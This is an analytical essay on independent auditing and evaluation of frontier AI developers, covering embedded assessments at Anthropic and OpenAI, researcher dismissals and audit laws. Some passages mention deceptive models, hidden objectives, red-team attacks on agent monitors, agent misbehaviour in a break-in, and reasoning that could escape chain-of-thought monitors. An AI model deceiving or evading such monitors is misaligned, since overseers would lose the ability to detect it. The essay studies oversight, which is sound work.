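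Outside research also can't replace disclosure on every subject. Researchers can test Claude for stereotypes by prompting it, but prompting can't reveal what a company paid the people who labelled its training data. Only the developer can report authoritatively on where the data came from, who moderated it, what training cost and which data centres it used. Outsiders can make some estimates for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party results on the environmental impact of Anthropic's models, all of which are closed.

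### Why some subjects go unreported

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the gaps. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but they list five from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil society group.

Some of the reasons were about reputation and business. One company employee called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies stay silent about the environment, "a touchy subject", to avoid looking bad. The first employee also said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Toxic language gets more attention partly because it is already part of corporate risk management. An offensive answer can embarrass a company's customers immediately, whereas a subtle bias may go unnoticed.

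Other reasons were practical. Interviewees complained that most social impacts lack good tests and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. One person at a nonprofit mentioned a shortage of research staff. Even energy use can be hard to report, because some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose where their data centres are.

Developers may therefore be unable to report well on privacy or working conditions, but this is a poor excuse for not reporting environmental impacts. Some developers reported these in detail in 2022, so doing so was feasible. Reuel and colleagues reasonably take the later decline in reporting as a sign that priorities changed.

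The interviews are better evidence of what the motives can be than of how common they are. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and those people's contacts. They also planned to show interviewees charts of the trends before asking for an explanation, which may have encouraged people to produce one. Because the interviews are anonymous, nobody can match a remark to a company's documents.

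### Outdated models

Research evaluations often test old models, which is their most obvious weakness. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They measured how far each paper's best model trailed the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

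That figure relies heavily on estimated test dates, because few papers report when they ran their tests. Among 746 papers that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The smaller figure may be closer to the truth, although researchers who record the date may be more careful about choosing a model. Slow publication doesn't seem to be the whole problem, since the models in these papers were already behind on the day of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor mention limited access as a possible reason but didn't test it.

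Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time between the release of the newest model each medical study names and the study's publication. This delay grew from an average of about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Randomised trials provide the most rigorous evidence but had some of the longest delays, with a median of 21 months, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post without peer review.

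Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame this mostly on the choice of model rather than on how long trials take. They point out that 62% of randomised trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints, and that the difference in delay disappears among studies of families still in development. But this doesn't separate the two explanations well. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when that was a sensible choice, and published in 2025 would count as having chosen a discontinued model. Removing such trials also removes some of the slowest ones. Only 22 trials remain, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some effect of slow research. Their suggestion that trials should treat the model as a replaceable part would help with either cause.

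Release evaluations are much less prone to outdated results, because the developer tests the newest model before anyone else can. The problem still occurs in a milder form when testers get an early snapshot, as UK AISI did with Opus 5. Developers may also change a model after launch, which makes their own results outdated too.

Developers also tend to be clearer about which model they tested. Anthropic specifies the snapshot behind its Opus 5 results, whereas half of the randomised trials that named a model didn't give enough detail to identify the version. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full. Without a date or version, readers can't tell whether a failure reported in a 2025 paper is a limitation of current models or one that developers have already fixed.

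### Limited access and academic incentives

Researchers outside a company usually have to test its models through the public product or API. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, could compare GPT-4.1's answers with OpenAI's rules but couldn't see how OpenAI had trained the model to follow them. API results also may not hold for the consumer product. Opus 5 handled conversations about self-harm much better with a claude.ai system prompt than without one, so an outsider who tested only the API could report a worse result than most website users would get.

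A developer can test both set-ups and a version without safeguards. Readers of a release evaluation see only what the developer publishes. A research paper may be based on less evidence, but readers can examine nearly all of it when the researchers share their prompts and answers.

Academic incentives create a different problem by encouraging researchers to overstate how broadly their findings apply. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general when the researchers tested only particular models. A paper titled "AI fails at diagnosis" will probably attract more readers than one about a single cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate in the other direction, as OpenAI arguably did in its launch post for Astra.

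Researchers also tend to study popular models. Reuel and colleagues found the most third-party work on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and much less on models from elsewhere. For a little-known model, the developer's release report may be the only evaluation, even if it is a bad one.

Academics also get more credit for a new method than for repeating an old one. All 16 models in SpecEval are more than a year older than Astra and Opus 5. Repeating the test for each new flagship would be inexpensive and would show customers whether the current model follows its developer's rules. But a fifth round of results would be hard to publish as original research. A developer tends to repeat its tests with every release, which makes its models easier to compare over time, though the comparison ends if it retires a test.

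## Whether deeper access justifies closer ties to the developer

Outside researchers such as Ahmed and colleagues can publish freely but have little access to the model. The developer's own staff have more, but they work for the developer. To combine deeper access with the freedom to publish, the developer has to give outsiders more access, and they then depend on the developer for it.

The definitions differ on whether limited access or close ties to the developer is the worse problem. Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify a contractor as a second party regardless of how much access it has. Proponents of internal auditing give priority to access. Brundage and colleagues want both access and independence, especially at their higher assurance levels. Whether deeper access justifies closer ties therefore depends largely on how much a tester gains from that access and what the developer gets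 in return.

### What auditors gain from seeing inside a model

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the gain from deeper access in three simulated audits. For each audit they trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied its access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to the numerical scores behind it, to the hidden layers, where the model does its intermediate calculations. Data was the number of queries the auditor could make, and compute was the size of the probe. If two combinations with different amounts of access produced equally good audits, an auditor could in principle make up for less access with more data or compute.

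In the first audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, A marks the person's group, and E means the average. If a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. The benefit of compute may come partly from the design, since a real auditor could probably just average the answers for each group and subtract.

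The second audit used the probe to detect manipulation. When queried, the simulated developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, which it had chosen to reverse the answer while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. On average, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries per model.

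Both audits used small synthetic classifiers with only five inputs each, 1,650 classifiers in the first and 1,500 in the second, so it's unclear how well the results carry over to a language model. The second audit also assumes a developer who cheats fairly carelessly, swapping the input but passing on the model's genuine internal calculations for the swapped one. Goyal and colleagues plausibly expect calculations to be harder to fabricate than a false answer, but they didn't test a developer who tried to fabricate them.

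The third audit used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model received an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive, then judged whether simple statements were true. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to identify the lies. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

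| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data didn't quite replace one hidden layer, though with Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one new kind, in which a model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. More data usually made the results on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learnt the peculiarities of the lies in their training data. An auditor worried about deception in a new model doesn't know what form it will take, so 0.67 may be a better guide to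 real audits than 0.99.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources can be "fungible", so auditors and companies could negotiate over all three. Their results support this only in part. In the fairness audit, access helped so little that there wasn't much to trade. In the lie-detection audit, data replaced access for one model in four. Their contour plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

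Still, the experiments suggest that not every tester needs to be inside the company. Researchers testing whether a model favours one group mostly need many queries, and have little reason to sign a restrictive agreement for deeper access. Deeper access does help testers who are looking for lies, but nearly all of the benefit comes from one layer, which a developer could in principle provide remotely.

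Goyal and colleagues didn't vary access to weights or training data, where the case for deep access looks stronger. In a 2025 auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, teams searched a model for a hidden objective, a goal it pursued without revealing it. As Goyal and colleagues recount, access to the weights and training data was enough to uncover the objective, while the team limited to API access failed. One game can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, or whether the API team would have succeeded with more time. But it suggests that some faults are very hard to find from outside, and developers are unlikely to send their weights and training data to an outside evaluator.

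### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this suits assessing risks from a company's own use of its models, such as an internal agent misbehaving unnoticed. The company's internal systems change constantly, so any copy it made for outsiders could soon be out of date.

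They also argue that on-site work can be safer for the developer. Remote testers may need credentials that someone could steal, whereas visitors can use company laptops in a locked room. Banks and nuclear plants already receive on-site inspectors, but those inspectors generally have legal powers to enter, while evaluators at AI companies have so far come by invitation.

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR said one of the flaws it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR has an interest in getting more access, but the assessment is still better evidence for embedding than a simulation, because it concerns a working system.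 The assessment was a pilot and covered only a narrow range of what Anthropic's agents do.

The second engagement followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, three researchers for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

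Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that OpenAI first planned for two days on site. The work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. The visits let the researchers ask for what was missing, but they still had to rely on OpenAI to provide it.

METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said the report otherwise lost nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

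This honest admission is probably the clearest evidence that depending on access has a downside. Money doesn't seem to explain it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. Still, the report was not gentle. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, it laid the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety.

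METR and Redwood also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, which became public only in October. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring of its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators weren't free to disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

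The pilot seems to have involved deeper access than the incident inquiry but less freedom to publish. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June suggests that evaluators can face limits on publishing even without deep access. METR (2026) tested the model mostly through an API, and had a version without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought and OpenAI's written answers to some questions. This was much less access than an employee would have, yet METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

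OpenAI had that power because of the contract, and would have had it even if METR's staff had worked in its offices. Keeping evaluators at a distance therefore doesn't guarantee that they can speak freely. A developer can give evaluators deep access and still let them decide what to publish, as long as it is willing to put both in writing.

### Terms that turn an assessment into a self-audit

Charnock and colleagues identify seven design choices for an embedded assessment, four of which are especially relevant to whether the evaluator works for the public or the developer. They don't rank the options by independence, so the last column is an inference.

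| Choice | Options | Closest to a self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | A short fixed period that only the developer can extend |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, periodic, after certain events, or unannounced | When the developer chooses |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | Nothing, or only a statement |
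| Escalation of serious concerns | No formal procedure, or to a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | No formal procedure, or only to an employee |

Disclosure matters most, because outsiders can't assess a report they never see. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding because it was unflattering. The evaluator would state whether any redactions affected the conclusions.

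However, they mention that a developer could manage its legal and reputational risks with an exit clause, which would let it withdraw before any findings were published. Such a clause would undo most of the benefit, because developers would tend to use it when the findings were bad.

Choosing the *timing* is less important but still gives the developer an advantage. A company that picks the date can fix problems first or avoid a review during a rushed launch. Unannounced visits would prevent this, and even a regular schedule would help.

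If a serious finding is escalated no further than a senior employee, it may stay with the people whose decisions caused the problem. Charnock and colleagues want developers to name an employee who is accountable for responding, but they also want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. They expect a government body to become the last resort as the practice matures. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt.

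*Duration* is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because the systems change quickly. Evaluators on a short visit can also easily run out of time, as the late transcripts at OpenAI show. But evaluators who stay for years may go easier on people they have come to know, as supplier auditors did. A nonprofit could keep a permanent presence at the developer and rotate its staff there, though rotation has had mixed results.

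Cooling-off periods could help here too, but only if they cover the developer that the evaluator assessed. Charnock and colleagues propose them mainly to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor. A rule that barred evaluators only from competitors would leave the company they had just assessed as their most obvious next employer, which is worse for independence than having no rule. They cite a better example from American banking, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

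A developer can control an evaluation through the access it grants. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and should get anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Without such a rule, a developer could let evaluators publish all their findings but limit their access so that they found very little.

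### From promises to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

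OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that the Reuters sources hadn't accurately described all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms.

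Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic can presumably approve its reports. Under the relational definition, that approval power would make Faculty's work part of Anthropic's self-audit, at least until the arrangement changes. Anthropic would learn more about its own systems, but a favourable report from Faculty would give outsiders limited assurance.

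In October, Anthropic also made an agreement with METR that sounds closer to Amodei's promise. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR's staff get office space, hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic's employees should share information with them. The agreement excludes categories such as model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. This exception could matter because a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought would then miss more. An evaluator of Anthropic's monitoring might need to know about the architecture, or at least about its effects.

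### The dispute over contacts with evaluators

Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the two sides disagree about why.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's October 9 statement, which said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in a public letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

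Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company told him this only verbally and didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' letter, covered in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

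Wang's case seems different. She told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Korbak and Balesni also say that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. The spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, she said. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI.

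Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's results. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to evaluators could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, particularly if the rule is vague. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would be sensible whichever account is right.

He also says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. This is one side's testimony, and OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, employees could become more cautious because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. That would hurt embedded evaluators, who can learn things in conversation that nobody has written down.

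### Four agreements at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three evaluate models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, saved versions of models and discussions with staff. This is much more access than most outside testers have had, but "some of the same" is weaker than Altman's promise of employee-like access.

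The terms vary a lot among the four. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary in the thezvi newsletter, includes many of the terms and quotes the announcements at length.

Apollo has the best protection on paper. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

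METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. This is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, and few outsiders have had the chance to do it. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it might report a serious problem in one of them only to OpenAI.

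Goodfire's work is the easiest to classify. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair. It is a form of supplementation and part of OpenAI's self-audit, however deep Goodfire's access is.

The rules on talking to employees have drawn the most criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee outside an approved list who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't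 publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Some of this is defensible. An engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, and a company has an interest in correcting it before it appears in a report. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But employees are unlikely to raise complaints about management through a process that begins by telling management, and the October dismissals won't have made this easier.

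Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it cites mostly come from Apollo and Transluce themselves. Its conclusion fits Goodfire better than Apollo. It is too sweeping for Apollo, which can report unwelcome findings and say what it couldn't assess.

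OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

A different objection from thezvi is that none of the four agreements is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for an auditor to test, so its work could meet Brundage and colleagues' general definition of an audit. But the claims are about how OpenAI's models behave and whether anyone would notice. An assessor could confirm all four without finding out whether OpenAI's leadership followed the company's risk framework when it launched Astra.

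## What laws and voluntary agreements accept as an independent audit

A law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to hire an outsider every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. None of OpenAI's four November agreements has checking this as its main purpose. In Europe, developers that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have agreed to have independent evaluators test their models. A company could call either check an independent audit, even though the Illinois check may not involve running the model and the European one may not show whether the company kept its own rules.

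| Text | Who may do the work | What they examine | When | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 (voluntary) | Qualified evaluators who don't depend on the developer | The model and its safeguards | Before the model goes on the EU market, with two exceptions | At most a summary |
| California SB 53 | Anyone, or nobody | Whatever the developer chooses | No set time, but the developer reports by deployment | A statement of how far third-party evaluators took part |
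| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | Every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | AI auditors, some of which the state will designate as experts | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Whenever a company wants an audit | Nothing about individual audits |
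| New York City Local Law 144 | An auditor with no part in making, selling or using the tool | How often a hiring tool selects people from different groups | In the year before use | A summary of the results |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work | Not specified | Nothing |

### Outside testing under the EU Code

The Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed it by September 2025, according to *AI Audits*, a policy memo from around that time. The memo adds that the Act explicitly requires third-party audits only for systems it classes as high-risk. Outside checks on general-purpose models come through the Code.

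The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves (Appendix 3.5). The four risks it specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including risks to non-discrimination, but a model that keeps giving struggling pupils Hispanic names wouldn't necessarily get an outside test.

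An evaluator counts as independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This is close to the reverse of the relational definition of a self-audit. It would probably exclude a firm whose reports need the developer's approval. It's less clear when a fee becomes financial dependence, since a large firm with fifty clients can afford to lose one, but a small firm that gets most of its income from a single developer can't.

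Evaluators must also get adequate access, information and time. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, although other evaluators may have had longer. Developers can't store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

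A developer can rely on its own tests in two cases. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the harm could occur and know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. A flagship model that is much better at hacking than earlier models couldn't qualify for this exception on cyber risk, but a cheaper and weaker model might.

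This exception makes sense because testing every small model from scratch would waste scarce expertise. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and the reference model can be one that was already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it.

The other exception is for a developer that can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Developers can partly influence how often this happens, because good testers may turn down a rushed job. *AI Audits* notes that a developer with no outside results must explain why in its Model Report. That report goes to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and may get nothing for a similarly safe model.

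### Disclosure in California and an audit in Illinois

According to *AI Audits*, drafts of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement on September 2, 2025. New York's RAISE Act also lost a similar requirement.

SB 53 still requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It could lawfully report that none were. SB 53 doesn't define a third-party evaluator either, so a developer could presumably count contractors like the four unnamed organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards.

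The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires an audit. This requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

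Under the Act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act has no accreditation scheme or cooling-off period.

Illinois gives the developer less control over what is published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets, for example, or details that would endanger public safety, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit. The auditor must disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

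It's less clear how much state officials will see. One clause gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions". Another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that they might have one.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to risks from its own use of its models. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That seems right, although the company decides how those processes are meant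 to work.

Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A careful auditor may have to check whether the company's public claims about a model are true, which could require testing the model or at least examining the tests closely.

An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have usefully required auditors to identify passages in a company's safety protocol that were too unclear for anyone to tell whether the company had complied. SB 315 lets auditors recommend improvements to how a company ensures compliance, but it does not expressly require them to warn when the framework itself is vague.

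The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short period of compliance to examine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay allows roughly a year and a half from the law's enactment to develop auditing expertise. The Act also lets a developer comply through a designated federal law, though not a voluntary accord, but only if the federal law requires audits at least as strict.

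### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

The final text of SB 813, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The bill's sponsor presented it as a framework for assessing safety risks, and an earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, also covered assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators dropped that option, which was closer to a model evaluation. The state will still choose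 organisations partly for their skill at assessing risk, so California may designate model testers under a law that defines an audit as a check of controls.

The criteria for independence closely follow the EU Code's wording but omit the ban on financial dependence. A designated organisation can charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result and financial ties don't affect its judgement.

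No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the state has until January 1, 2028 to write its criteria. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This rule gives developers less reason to seek a lenient auditor than the liability protection in Freedman's proposal would, but perhaps also little reason to pay for an audit. Designated organisations must report annually to the state on their methods and relevant changes in funding, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish an audit's findings.

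### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's rules exclude as auditors anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The pymetrics employees who co-wrote the audit of their own company's software wouldn't have qualified. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

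The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish a summary that includes these ratios, but it sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

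Brundage and colleagues would probably call this an evaluation, because the auditor measures how the tool treats people and doesn't have to decide whether anybody met a standard. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, must reach a conclusion about compliance but doesn't necessarily have to measure anything about the model.

### The four layers of the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. It isn't legally binding and carries no penalties. The National Law Review describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits.

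- *Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model could break into technical systems in unintended ways.
- *An internal team* determines whether the controls work as intended and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
- *An external auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection actually work.
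- *An independent committee of the board* oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Which of these layers is a self-audit depends on the definition.

| Layer | A self-audit if the word covers all release-time evaluations? | A self-audit if control by the developer decides? | A self-audit if an audit must be a check against a standard? |
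|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Only the tests that form part of a release | Yes, where they include assessments of a model | No, they are what an auditor would examine |
| Internal team | Only if it tests a model for a release | Yes | Yes, if it is qualified and works to stated criteria |
| External auditor or evaluator | Yes, if it tests a model for a release | Only if the company controls its work | No, because an outsider does it |
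| Board committee | No | Only if it makes its own assessment | No, it relies on other people's checks |

Most people would probably take "self-audit" to mean the work of the internal team. The release-time definition mostly excludes that team, because checking whether controls work is different from evaluating a model for a launch, but it can include the external evaluator. This strange result is another reason to doubt the definition.

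The board committee could make the internal team more credible by letting it report to the committee without going through the executives whose work it checks. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

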